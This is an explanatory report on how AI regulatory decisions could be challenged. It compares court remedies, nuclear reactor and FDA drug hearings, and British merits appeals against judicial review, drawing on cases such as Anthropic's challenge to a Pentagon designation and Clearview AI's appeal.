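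The government wants judges to protect only the people or groups that sue. Ronald Levin, a law professor, says it would then take longer to remove unlawful rules (Raw Story's *Trump's new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026)).

### One developer against a nationwide AI rule

Suppose an agency bars five companies from releasing frontier models until a government laboratory has tested them. One company proves that the agency unlawfully skipped public comment.

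An injunction limited to that company would let it release its model immediately while its four rivals waited for the laboratory. The rivals would have to bring their own cases, in which *United States v. Mendoza* (1984) would let the government reargue the point it had lost. An appeals court's ruling would bind judges in that circuit and help the rivals win quickly, but the government could avoid such a ruling by not appealing. It would then keep enforcing the rule against the rivals.

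A class action probably wouldn't help the rivals, because a class must have too many members for all of them to join the case individually. The thousands of hospitals that use the models could meet that requirement more easily.

The limited injunction would keep the tests in place for four of the five companies. But the exempt company's model might be the one that most needed testing, because a company that expects to fail has a strong reason to sue. If its early release attracted its rivals' customers, the rivals would have more reason to press for weaker tests.

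Vacatur would treat all five companies equally, but it would end compulsory testing for all of them until the agency issued a new rule. In the meantime, one of them could publish a dangerous model's weights. A court could reduce that risk by cancelling only the unlawful part of the rule, or by delaying vacatur long enough for the agency to issue a lawful interim rule.

Vacatur may be the only useful remedy for challengers that a rule harms but does not regulate. In *Corner Post* (2024), a North Dakota truck stop challenged a rule that let banks charge it higher debit-card fees than it thought the law allowed. Justice Kavanaugh pointed out that an order not to enforce the rule against the truck stop would not have helped, because the rule regulated the banks. A hospital harmed by an unlawfully weak AI rule would be in the same position.

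Vacatur also lets an administration drop a rule it dislikes. Law360's *High Court Refuses To Undo Texas Immigration Rule Deal* reported that in October 2026 Justice Alito refused to undo a settlement in which a Texas judge had vacated a federal immigration rule, despite objections from three cities and an advocacy group. An administration that opposed the AI testing rule could likewise settle with one developer and end the tests for every developer, without the public comment and reasoned explanation that repeal normally requires.

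### Why Hesai and Anthropic got different remedies

Courts usually vacate an unlawful decision, but they can leave it in place while the agency corrects it. They consider how serious the agency's errors are and how much disruption vacating the decision would cause, especially if the agency might later make the same decision lawfully. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit left an unlawful EPA decision in force because vacating it would have been "economically disastrous" and might have caused blackouts.

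Garcia reached the same kind of result in *Hesai* by following the D.C. Circuit's rulings on Iranian opposition groups. In those cases the court left the terrorist listings in place because of the government's security concerns, while officials provided the missing procedure. Garcia thought the Pentagon's relisting of Hesai in June arguably weakened the security case for keeping the old listing, but made vacating that listing less important.

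Nine days later, Judge Lin vacated Anthropic's designation under section 3252 and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She distinguished *Hesai* because the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors there, while Anthropic had also shown that officials exceeded their powers. Officials can make up for a missing hearing by holding one later, but they can't give themselves a power that Congress withheld. The government also failed to show that vacatur would cause harm, even though a preliminary order had blocked both measures for more than five months.

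The distinction between procedure and substance is less clear than this suggests, since courts often vacate rules because the agency skipped public comment. Hesai may also have received a weaker remedy partly because the D.C. Circuit did not rule on its claims about the statute and the evidence. A developer challenging a shutdown therefore has good reason to press the court to rule on its substantive claims too.

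In the hypothetical suspension case, a court might leave the order in force if the agency's tests looked sound and its only mistake was failing to hear from the developer. The court would be much more likely to vacate the order if the statute didn't cover the break-in at all.

Lin also issued an injunction, although the government argued that Anthropic could not have both vacatur and an injunction. In the genetically modified alfalfa case, the Supreme Court had said that an injunction is unnecessary if vacatur is enough. Lin found that vacatur would neither deal with the President's instruction to all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products nor prevent officials from retaliating again.

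Anthropic also had to show harm that money could not adequately repair. Lin relied on the continuing violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights and on the company's revenue forecast, which the defendants had not rebutted. Without an injunction, Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in total revenue in 2026. The injunction applies to agencies but not to the President, who was not a defendant. Agencies can still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

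### Losses that a court can't reverse

Vacating an unlawful shutdown order lets a developer sell its model again but doesn't bring back its customers. By the end of a 90-day shutdown, a hospital that used the model to read scans might have bought a replacement and retrained its staff. If a regulator unlawfully approved the release of a model's weights, a court could vacate the approval and forbid the developer to distribute more copies, but it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

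Compensation is unlikely. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, but a restriction on using property often doesn't count as a taking. Courts consider the owner's loss and reasonable expectations, and the nature of the restriction. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer that keeps its model weights and can resume sales after 90 days would have difficulty making a stronger case.

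Proving that an order was unlawful can even weaken a claim for compensation, because the government pays only for takings that it authorised. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit still let landlords seek compensation for the pandemic eviction ban, although the Supreme Court had found that the agency that imposed it probably lacked the power to do so. But the ban had forced landlords to let tenants remain on their property, and courts require compensation more readily for physical occupation than for lost sales.

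Customers have an even weaker claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's output during the First World War, and a buyer lost a valuable contract for some of it. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract.

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims over policy judgements, even when officials abuse their discretion. It also excludes claims for interference with contracts, which would rule out compensation for much of what a developer loses in a shutdown.

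Someone injured by an approved model might have a better case if the regulator had skipped a required step. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine that the government had licensed, allegedly without receiving the required test data. The Supreme Court let the family sue because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory duty. The family of a patient harmed by an AI model could make the same argument if the regulator had approved the model without a required test, but they would probably lose if the regulator had run the test and misjudged the result.

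### When the government doesn't obey

Even a strong remedy works only if officials comply with it. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Trump administration faced accusations of defying judges in about a third of the more than 160 lawsuits in which a judge had made a substantive ruling against it. These accusations are not findings of contempt, but they suggest that a party who wins against a regulator can't assume it will obey the order.

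Judges can hold an agency in contempt, but Nicholas Parrillo's *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018) found that higher courts had almost always blocked fines or imprisonment for federal agencies and their officials. Being held in contempt still had some effect, because officials and their lawyers considered it shameful. It therefore gives a court less influence over officials who publicly welcome a fight with judges.

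Officials could also formally obey an order vacating a suspension while privately pressing the developer to keep its model offline. An injunction that barred retaliation and required regular compliance reports would give the developer an order it could enforce, provided it was willing to report the pressure.

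## How do hearings on reactors and drugs work?

The MONITOR Act would require federal approval for an advanced AI model, much as US companies have long needed it to run a nuclear reactor or sell a new drug. The reactor and drug systems give outsiders different rights. People who live near a planned reactor can demand a hearing, call experts and appeal to a court. Patients who distrust a new drug usually can't see the application and have no right to a hearing on it.

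### A reactor application

A company that wants to build a reactor applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Once its staff accept the application for review, the NRC publishes a notice. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act then offers a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected", as the NRC (2026) noted when it proposed new hearing rules in March.

That person files a petition to intervene and must show standing. The NRC borrows the courts' test but generally presumes that anyone living within 50 miles of a new reactor meets it. The petition must also contain at least one admissible contention, meaning a specific objection to the application. The petitioner has to:

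- state the issue precisely and explain the basis for it;
- show that it falls within the scope of the proceeding and matters to a finding the agency must make;
- supply supporting facts or expert opinion;
- identify what is wrong with the application or missing from it, so that there is a genuine dispute with the applicant.

A similar test would keep most general fears about AI out of a licensing hearing. A petition arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone would fail because it doesn't dispute anything specific in the application. A petitioner would do much better to cite the page where the developer assumes its monitoring catches 99 per cent of attempted break-ins, and attach a security researcher's test in which it caught 60 per cent. But the researcher would need to see the application and use the model before its release. Petitioners also can't normally challenge the NRC's own regulations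 in a hearing. If an AI regulator had set its limit for hacking ability by regulation, the researcher could argue that the model exceeded the limit but not that the limit was too lax.

A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, decides whether to admit each contention. If it admits one, the petitioner becomes a party alongside the applicant and the NRC's staff. The parties exchange documents and file written testimony, and the board questions the witnesses. Since the NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) made most hearings less formal, a party has usually needed the board's permission to cross-examine. The applicant must prove that it should get the licence. The losing side can ask the commissioners who head the agency to review the decision, and then petition a federal court of appeals.

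The Act also requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects. These mandatory hearings used to mainly confirm that the staff's finished review was adequate, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026). In June the NRC moved them towards the start of the process and, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains, made them more like informal meetings. The public will be able to speak while the staff can still act on their comments, but nobody will publicly question the finished review unless an opponent has obtained a contested hearing.

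### Three rulings on the role of outsiders

The courts first strengthened the position of reactor opponents and later limited it. In *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), a citizens' group challenged rules that let licensing boards ignore a reactor's environmental effects unless a party raised them. The D.C. Circuit held that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had to consider those effects itself, even if no party raised them. Reactor licensing largely stopped for about a year and a half while the agency wrote the missing environmental studies.

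In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court held without dissent that courts generally can't add procedures that neither Congress nor the agency has required. It reversed the D.C. Circuit, which had rejected an early version of the waste table from *Baltimore Gas*, partly because opponents never got to cross-examine the main witness. In a companion case about a Michigan reactor, the Court let the agency disregard opponents' suggestion to save energy instead, because they had not developed the point. If Congress wants critics of an AI model to be able to cross-examine the laboratory that tested it, the statute will have to provide for that.

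The most recent ruling, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), concerned a licence to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The state sent the NRC critical comments but never petitioned to intervene. Fasken, a company with land nearby, did petition, but the NRC refused. Both challenged the licence in the Fifth Circuit, which threw it out. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three because the law lets only a "party" seek review of an NRC licensing decision, and commenting does not make someone a party. Fasken could challenge its exclusion, but it had already done so in the D.C. Circuit and lost. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought both challengers had participated enough to count as parties.

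If an AI licensing law used the same wording, the hospital in the hypothetical case could lose its right to sue by sending a letter instead of a formal petition. The agency would also have some control over who could sue it, because it would first decide who became a party.

### Faster hearings

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, from May 2025, told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on keeping existing ones running within a year. Congress had already directed the agency in 2024 to finish hearings within two years of accepting an application. The NRC responded with a rule that took effect on 3 December 2026, so nobody has yet tried it in a real case. It divides hearings into three tracks, as Gayed (2026) sets out in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*:

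| Track | Typical case | Time to request a hearing | Target for completion after notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactor without an already approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most licence renewals and amendments | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Small power increases based on more accurate measurement | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

Previous hearings often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC used to plan on about nine months for the stage at which a board hears evidence, but that stage took substantially longer on average. It now expects three and a half to four and a half months. Most of the time saved comes from starting this stage as soon as the board admits a contention, without waiting for the staff to finish their review. Opponents may therefore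 have to argue their case before they know what the staff have found.

The NRC dropped some of the harsher parts of its March proposal. One would have made petitioners submit much more of their evidence at the start. Another would have stopped community groups from appearing without a lawyer, because the agency thought non-lawyers often misunderstood the procedure. The final rule doesn't raise the standard for admitting a contention.

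Gayed also reports that the NRC expects 15 proceedings a year to draw a hearing request. It expects boards to grant a request in about 60 per cent of them, and about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing. The agency expects the new rule to cut combined annual spending by applicants, opponents and the agency itself from $59.9 million to $46.5 million. An applicant would still put about 3,000 hours of work into each proceeding.

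The agency is also narrowing its independent technical review. On 12 November it announced that its standing committee of outside reactor experts would focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other issues important to safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). An AI regulator that copied this approach would have to decide which models are novel before the experts reviewed them.

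### A drug application

A drug company has to show the FDA that its product is safe and, through well-controlled trials, that it works. The agency's doctors and statisticians often reanalyse the raw data. The statute gives the FDA 180 days to act on an application, but the agency usually works to longer targets agreed with the industry, about 10 months for a standard application.

The FDA may consult an advisory committee of outside experts, which normally meets in public. Anyone can ask to speak for a few minutes. The committee votes, but the FDA can disregard the result. In November 2020, for example, none of the 11 voting members of one committee thought a key trial of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm was good enough evidence that the drug worked, but the FDA approved it seven months later.

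If the FDA isn't satisfied, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. Most companies then run another trial, revise the application or give up. A company can instead ask for a formal hearing, but the FDA has routinely refused by deciding that there is no real factual dispute, as Arnold & Porter's *Lessons from Vanda v. FDA* (2025) describes.

Vanda Pharmaceuticals spent years trying to get such a hearing. It wanted to sell its sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag, and its application had been pending for almost 2,000 days when a judge ordered the FDA to act in 2024. The FDA then refused the application without a hearing. In August 2025, the D.C. Circuit (2025) set that refusal aside. As Hogan Lovells explains in *Court gives new life to the post-CRL administrative hearing process*, the FDA can skip a hearing if nobody genuinely disputes the material facts, but it had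 wrongly dismissed specific, reasoned evidence from Vanda's experts. The FDA has since agreed to hold a hearing, which Vanda says may be the first formal one on a drug in more than 40 years (Fierce Pharma's *FDA answers Vanda's yearslong call for public hearing*).

Vanda Pharmaceuticals' *Vanda PDUFA Complaint* (2024), from a suit over the same drug's use for insomnia, describes another problem. The law requires the FDA to approve an application or offer a hearing, but the agency had instead sent a letter saying that deficiencies prevented further discussion. Vanda argued that such letters protect the FDA from judicial review. An AI regulator could avoid review in the same way by answering every application with a request for more tests. A statute could prevent this by letting the developer treat the second such request as a refusal and appeal it.

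### Taking a drug off the market

A drug's maker has a right to a hearing before the FDA withdraws approval, except in an emergency such as the phenformin suspension. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long this can take. The FDA approved it in 2011 on preliminary evidence, on condition that the maker run a larger trial. By early 2019 that trial had failed to show a benefit. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the FDA held a hearing two years later and withdrew approval in April 2023. Doctors could still prescribe the drug for about four years after the trial failed.

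Outsiders can't demand a hearing on a drug's approval or withdrawal. They can comment, or file a citizen petition asking the FDA to act. The agency has to respond within 180 days, but it can respond by saying it needs more time. After *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, most people who think an approval was a mistake won't have standing to challenge it in court either.

| | Reactors | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
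| Who can demand a hearing | The applicant, and anyone with standing and an admissible contention | The company |
| When outsiders can speak | Before the licence, as parties | At an advisory meeting if there is one, or by petition |
| Evidence | A largely public application, and testimony from both sides' experts | Confidential trial data; outsiders rely mainly on published research |
| Main cost | Lawyers and experts for months; opponents pay for their own | An application fee of more than $4 million, and the trials |

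### Did opponents delay nuclear power?

Supporters of nuclear power have blamed intervenors for slow licensing since the 1970s. Two plants give them good evidence, but the opponents there were a county and a state, which could withhold cooperation that the licences depended on. An ordinary citizens' group cannot do that. The owner of Shoreham, on Long Island, finished the plant in the mid-1980s but did not get a full-power licence until 1989, because Suffolk County had decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely. The plant never sold power commercially. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, was completed in 1986 but waited more than three years for its licence, mainly because Massachusetts refused to take part in evacuation planning.

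Research on the whole industry mostly points to other causes. Charles Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) found that the real cost of building a reactor rose 142 per cent between 1971 and 1978. He attributed the increase mainly to safety standards that regulators tightened as more reactors opened and more faults came to light. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect factors such as labour supervision accounted for more than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987. Both studies measured costs rather than construction time, and neither isolated the effect of hearings. More recently, the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia opened about seven years late because of problems that arose after the NRC had licensed them.

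Opponents also found weaknesses by cross-examining the Atomic Energy Commission's witnesses. In 1972 and 1973 they questioned them about the systems meant to stop an overheating reactor from melting, and learned that some of the agency's own experts doubted its assumptions. The agency lowered the maximum permitted fuel-rod temperature from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. An AI laboratory's staff might have similar doubts that never reach the final report. Opponents rarely had such success, however. Steven Ebbin and Raphael Kasper studied several reactor disputes in *Citizen Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1974) and concluded that the agency and the applicant had usually settled the outcome before the hearing began.

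Even if hearings did little to slow nuclear power, they could be the main cause of delay in an AI licensing system. A reactor takes ten years to build, while an AI model could start earning money as soon as it is finished.

### Does closed review favour drug companies?

Aduhelm is the critics' best example of closed review going wrong. FDA staff and Biogen, the drug's maker, worked so closely that they wrote a joint briefing for the advisory committee. Congressional investigators later called the approval process "rife with irregularities". Company fees fund much of the FDA's drug review, and opponents have no right to see the data or question the reviewers.

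Secrecy has also let companies control what the public learns about refusals. Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of the FDA's refusal letters with the companies' announcements. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients taking the drug, and only one company mentioned this in its press release. The FDA began publishing such letters in 2025.

But the FDA often turns down drug companies. Of the 302 applications for new drugs from 2000 to 2012 that Sacks and colleagues (2014) examined, the agency approved only half on the first attempt, though nearly three quarters eventually succeeded. A reviewer with the raw data and the power to reject an application can be a tougher opponent than a citizens' group with neither. The agency may even be too cautious, because the public notices when an approved drug kills people but rarely when a delayed drug would have saved them.

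Deadlines may be a bigger problem than secrecy. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the NRC's new timetable may carry a similar risk, as may any AI law that gives a regulator 30 days to finish its tests.

### Why AI models are harder to license

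The reactor procedure is too slow for every model. Even the expedited track takes about five months, and developers release new frontier models every few months. The NRC partly avoids this problem by approving a standard reactor design once. Opponents of a particular plant then can't reopen the questions that the approval settled. An AI regulator could hold one full hearing on a developer's testing methods and safeguards, then allow only short written objections to each release. That would work poorly if a new model had an ability that the approved tests didn't measure.

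Drug law offers a way to handle updates to AI models. A manufacturer needs approval before making a major change to a drug or how it is made, but can report a minor one at the end of the year. Since 2022 the FDA has had express power to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, so makers of AI diagnostic software can retrain it within agreed limits without applying again. Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know what further training will change, and customers can alter what it does by connecting it to new tools.

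It is also unclear who would count as a neighbour of an AI model. The NRC can draw a 50-mile circle around a reactor, but a model that can break into servers could harm people anywhere. Congress could limit hearings to people who use the model or run systems it could plausibly attack. A looser test might lead to thousands of petitions, and a stricter one might leave the developer as the only party.

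Finally, reactor and drug regulators have agreed ways to measure risk. Drug reviewers can compare patients who took the medicine with patients who took a placebo. In 1986 the NRC adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's existing risk of accidental death. No comparable measure exists for the chance that an AI model will help someone make a biological weapon. The nuclear regulator also began without one, and had licensed dozens of reactors before the first comprehensive estimate of accident risk appeared in 1975. But without an agreed measure, the parties to an AI hearing would spend much of their time arguing about whether the test results are meaningful.

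## Should an appeal retake the decision or only check its lawfulness?

When a drug company sues in the United States over a refusal to approve its drug, the court decides whether the refusal was lawful. In a merits appeal, a tribunal decides afresh whether the refusal was right. Britain has used both approaches, and in 2017 it switched telecoms from merits appeals to review of lawfulness. American law rarely offers a merits appeal outside the agency, except for some fines, where the Constitution can require a jury.

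### One refusal, two kinds of appeal

In the earlier hypothetical, a regulator refused to approve a model because it completed 22 of 40 simulated attacks, above the limit of half. Suppose the developer objects that the marking software counted five failures as successes because the model had printed the target file's name without opening it. Without those five, the score would be 17 out of 40, or 42.5 per cent. The regulator considers the objection and replies that finding the file was the hard part of the attack.

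A reviewing court would ask whether that reply was reasonable and supported by the record. It probably was, so the refusal would stand even if the judge thought the developer had the better argument.

A merits tribunal could question the people who wrote the marking software and read the logs of the five attempts. It could also look at a test the developer ran after the refusal. If it sided with the developer, it could find that the true score was 17 and, if the statute allowed, approve the model itself.

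Even a merits tribunal doesn't usually decide the case afresh. In *T-Mobile v Ofcom* (2008), the Court of Appeal thought it inconceivable that EU telecoms law required "a fully equipped duplicate regulatory body waiting in the wings". The appeal body had to look for a material mistake. Under the same approach, a developer appealing an AI regulator's decision would still have to say what the regulator got wrong.

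### What Britain changed in 2017

From 2003, companies could appeal on the merits against decisions by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. The appeals went to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, whose panels combine lawyers with economists and other specialists. The Digital Economy Act 2017 required the tribunal to apply the principles of judicial review instead.

Ministers argued that appeals had become long, expensive repeats of Ofcom's work, and that large companies had good reason to appeal when winning was worth far more than the legal fees. The pay-TV dispute fits that description. In March 2010 Ofcom ordered Sky to offer its main sports channels to rival broadcasters at prices Ofcom had set. The tribunal overturned the order in August 2012, the Court of Appeal sent the case back in February 2014, and Ofcom dropped the requirement in November 2015.

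The industry replied that companies appealed because Ofcom made mistakes, and that weaker review would leave expensive mistakes uncorrected. The pay-TV case partly supports this, since the tribunal found that Ofcom had misjudged Sky's willingness to do a deal. More than half of the delay came after the tribunal's ruling, and judicial review can also lead to further appeals.

Two disputes about the lines that BT leases to businesses allow a rough comparison. In April 2016 Ofcom ordered BT to let rivals use its unlit optical fibre. BT appealed on the merits, and about 15 months later the tribunal found that Ofcom had defined the market wrongly. Under the new test, TalkTalk and Vodafone challenged Ofcom's next review of that market and lost about eight months after Ofcom's decision. Ministers would have expected the later case to be quicker and harder to win. But the challengers may have lost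 simply because Ofcom's second decision was better, and two cases are too few to tell.

### Forms in between

Other British laws mix the two models.

| Decisions | Who hears the challenge | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, until 2017 | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Decide the merits, then send the matter back with directions |
| Telecoms, since 2017 | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Cancel an unlawful decision |
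| Online Safety Act 2023 | Upper Tribunal for platform categories, enforcement decisions and fines; High Court for most other decisions | Cancel an unlawful decision |
| Digital markets, since 2024 | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Cancel an unlawful decision; decide penalties on the merits |
| Financial services | Upper Tribunal | Hear new evidence; set the punishment in disciplinary cases, but otherwise dismiss the case or send it back with findings |
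| Data protection | First-tier Tribunal | Review the facts and substitute its own decision |

The approach used in financial regulation would suit the case of the refused AI model fairly well. If the tribunal found that the score was 17, the regulator would have to reconsider on that basis, but officials would still decide whether to approve the model. In disciplinary cases the tribunal can change the penalty itself. In 2025 it upheld a ban on Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, but cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million.

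A data protection case shows how finding the facts afresh on appeal can change the outcome. The Information Commissioner fined Doorstep Dispensaree, a London pharmacy supplier, £275,000 for leaving an estimated 500,000 or so documents containing patients' records in unlocked containers. The evidence on appeal showed that there were about 67,000, and in 2021 the tribunal reduced the fine to £92,000. A court checking only lawfulness might have accepted the Commissioner's estimate if it had a reasonable basis.

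The digital markets law lets the competition regulator impose special rules on the largest technology companies and fine them up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Parliament gave these companies a merits appeal on the penalty only, a split similar to the one in EU law, where the courts have full jurisdiction over fines. The tribunal still applies judicial review principles to the finding that a company broke the rules, so it may have to set a fair fine for a breach it would not have found itself.

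### Clearview AI

In the most prominent British appeal over an order against an AI company, the parties have argued for more than four years about whether the regulator had any power over the company. Clearview AI, an American firm, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police and security agencies. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The notice required Clearview to delete UK residents' data.

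Clearview won its initial appeal in October 2023. The First-tier Tribunal held that data protection law didn't apply because the company worked only for foreign governments, according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). It interpreted "behavioural monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting and sorting images for someone else to search later, even with no human watching. It also held that the exemption for state activities didn't cover a private supplier like Clearview. It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law.

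Clearview appealed again, and the three-day hearing in October 2026 was still about jurisdiction (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour and argues that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). An appeal normally suspends an enforcement notice, so Clearview has not had to delete the data while it litigates.

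A year before that hearing, *The Data Brief*, by barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, already said the delay showed how hard global technology companies are to regulate. But the case is weak evidence against merits appeals, because the argument so far has been about what the law means, and a court checking only lawfulness would have had to decide that too. Critics have a stronger case against the automatic suspension. If the same rule applied to an AI shutdown order, a developer could keep a dangerous model online for years by appealing.

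Long appeals can also change what a regulator attempts. *London calling*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes it as unsurprising that the Commissioner has settled recent cases to avoid such resource-intensive appeals.

### The 2026 challenges to Ofcom

The Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users, particularly children, from illegal and harmful content. In February 2026 Ofcom ordered Meta, TikTok and X to hand over detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful posts. The Act provides no appeal against such a notice, so the companies went to the High Court for judicial review. Meta said the request covered seven of its services and had no clearly defined purpose, while Ofcom said it had already narrowed the request, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*.

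The companies lost on 30 October. They had argued, among other things, that Ofcom had used a general power to get around the limits on a more specific one, which covers the transparency reports that platforms must publish. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the judges accepted that a regulator may not do this, but found that Ofcom had not done so because it wanted the data for its own work, which was a different purpose. An AI developer could use the same principle if, for example, a regulator used its power to request information to hold up a release.

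The companies also said that Ofcom had first decided to build a database and then looked for a justification. The court held that a regulator may be strongly inclined towards a decision as long as its mind isn't closed, and Ofcom had consulted before it acted.

X had complained that compliance would cost it millions of pounds, but the judges rejected the claim that the demands were disproportionate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). A merits tribunal could have decided for itself which of the requested figures Ofcom needed and struck out the rest.

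Meta's challenge to Ofcom's fines and fees has more money at stake and was still undecided at the end of October. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its "qualifying worldwide revenue", whichever is greater, and it charges fees based on the same revenue. Meta says that Ofcom defined the term too broadly and that a few companies will bear most of the regulator's costs. Ofcom replies that the rules set only a maximum fine, and its lawyer called Meta's attack on its expertise "outlandish" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court*). The Computer & Communications Industry Association and the games company Epic intervened, according to Hickie (2026) in *Ruth Kennedy and Rupert Paines in Online Safety Act JR*, and a children's rights group, 5Rights, supports Ofcom.

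Meta has separately appealed against Ofcom's decision to put WhatsApp and Instagram in a category with extra duties (The News International, *Meta fights Ofcom over new WhatsApp and Instagram online safety requirements*, 2026). Limiting appeals to judicial review, rather than allowing merits appeals, has evidently not discouraged large companies from suing.

### Agency judges and juries in the United States

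The closest American equivalent to a merits tribunal usually sits inside the agency, although the National Transportation Safety Board, which reviews FAA decisions, is independent of the FAA. Within an agency, an administrative law judge hears witnesses and writes a decision, which the heads of the agency can then retake in full. These judges have some protection against dismissal, but in 2025 the Justice Department said it would no longer defend that protection in court.

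For fines, the Seventh Amendment may require more, because it preserves the right to a jury in lawsuits of the kind that English common-law courts once heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury, because civil penalties are meant to punish and securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling threatened more than 200 statutes.

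The Court limited the damage in June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four phone companies between $12 million and $80 million for mishandling customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains why the justices upheld the procedure by eight votes to one. The FCC can't collect its fines itself. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the case to a jury, which doesn't have to defer to the agency's findings. Until then the company owes no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against it in other matters.

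If the Department of Homeland Security could collect the AI Kill Switch Act's daily fines without a jury trial, a developer would have a good argument against them under *Jarkesy*. The government would cite *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed an agency to impose fines for breaking new workplace-safety duties that had no common-law equivalent. The duty to obey an AI shutdown order is also new in this sense, but a fine for carelessly releasing a harmful model would look more like an ordinary negligence claim. Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the FCC's procedure.

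AT&T's FCC fine did not grow while it waited for a jury, but a developer that defied a shutdown order would owe more every day. Under the July FRONTIER Act, it could owe $450 million over the 45 days of a provisional order, before it could get ordinary judicial review. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a state can't make penalties so heavy that a railway would not dare to challenge the state's rates in court. A safer AI statute would let developers get a quick ruling on the order before the largest fines began to accumulate.

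Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), the jury would need to decide only whether the developer broke the law, and the judge could set the fine. A jury would not decide on the shutdown order, because an order to stop doing something resembles an injunction, which courts have historically granted without a jury. A developer could therefore get a completely new trial over a fine but only a review of the administrative record over a shutdown that cost it far more.

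### Which model suits an AI regulator?

Accuracy is the best argument for merits appeals. The Doorstep case depended on a number that somebody could count, and the dispute over the marking software is similar. But regulated companies bring most appeals, so a tribunal mainly corrects decisions that were too strict. If a regulator faces a trial whenever it refuses a model but never when it approves one, it has a reason to approve more. The telecoms law reduced this problem by giving a right of appeal to anyone affected by a decision, including the company's rivals. An AI law could give the same right to a hospital that relies on the model or fears an attack by it.

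Supporters point out that an engineer on the panel could read the test logs, which few judges can do. But the regulator would still have a whole laboratory, and a panel member who left the industry five years ago might know less than the regulator's junior staff. Such a gap in expertise would matter little for checking five disputed attempts, but a good deal for judging whether the test was a sensible measure of danger.

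A merits appeal with live witnesses normally takes longer than a judicial review argued on documents, but it may end the dispute sooner, because a regulator that loses a judicial review can often refuse again. If a model will be out of date within a year, a second refusal could be as bad for its developer as losing the case. A long appeal does more harm when the order under appeal is suspended, so a shutdown order should stay in force during a merits appeal unless the tribunal decides otherwise.

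Critics also say that merits appeals favour companies that can pay for teams of lawyers and experts. Judicial review favours them too, as the Ofcom cases show, but a full rehearing gives them more to spend money on. A tribunal could limit the number of experts and the length of the hearing, but strict limits would also hurt a small developer with a complicated case.

The objection about accountability is harder to answer. How much hacking ability the public should tolerate is a political choice, and voters can't remove a tribunal that gets it wrong. The tribunal could therefore decide what the score was, but not what the limit should be. But even the score can depend on policy, since somebody has to decide whether finding a file counts as a successful attack. If the regulator had to publish its definition of success before running the test, the tribunal could check whether the five attempts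 met it without choosing a definition of its own.

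## How can decisions under the EU AI Act be challenged?

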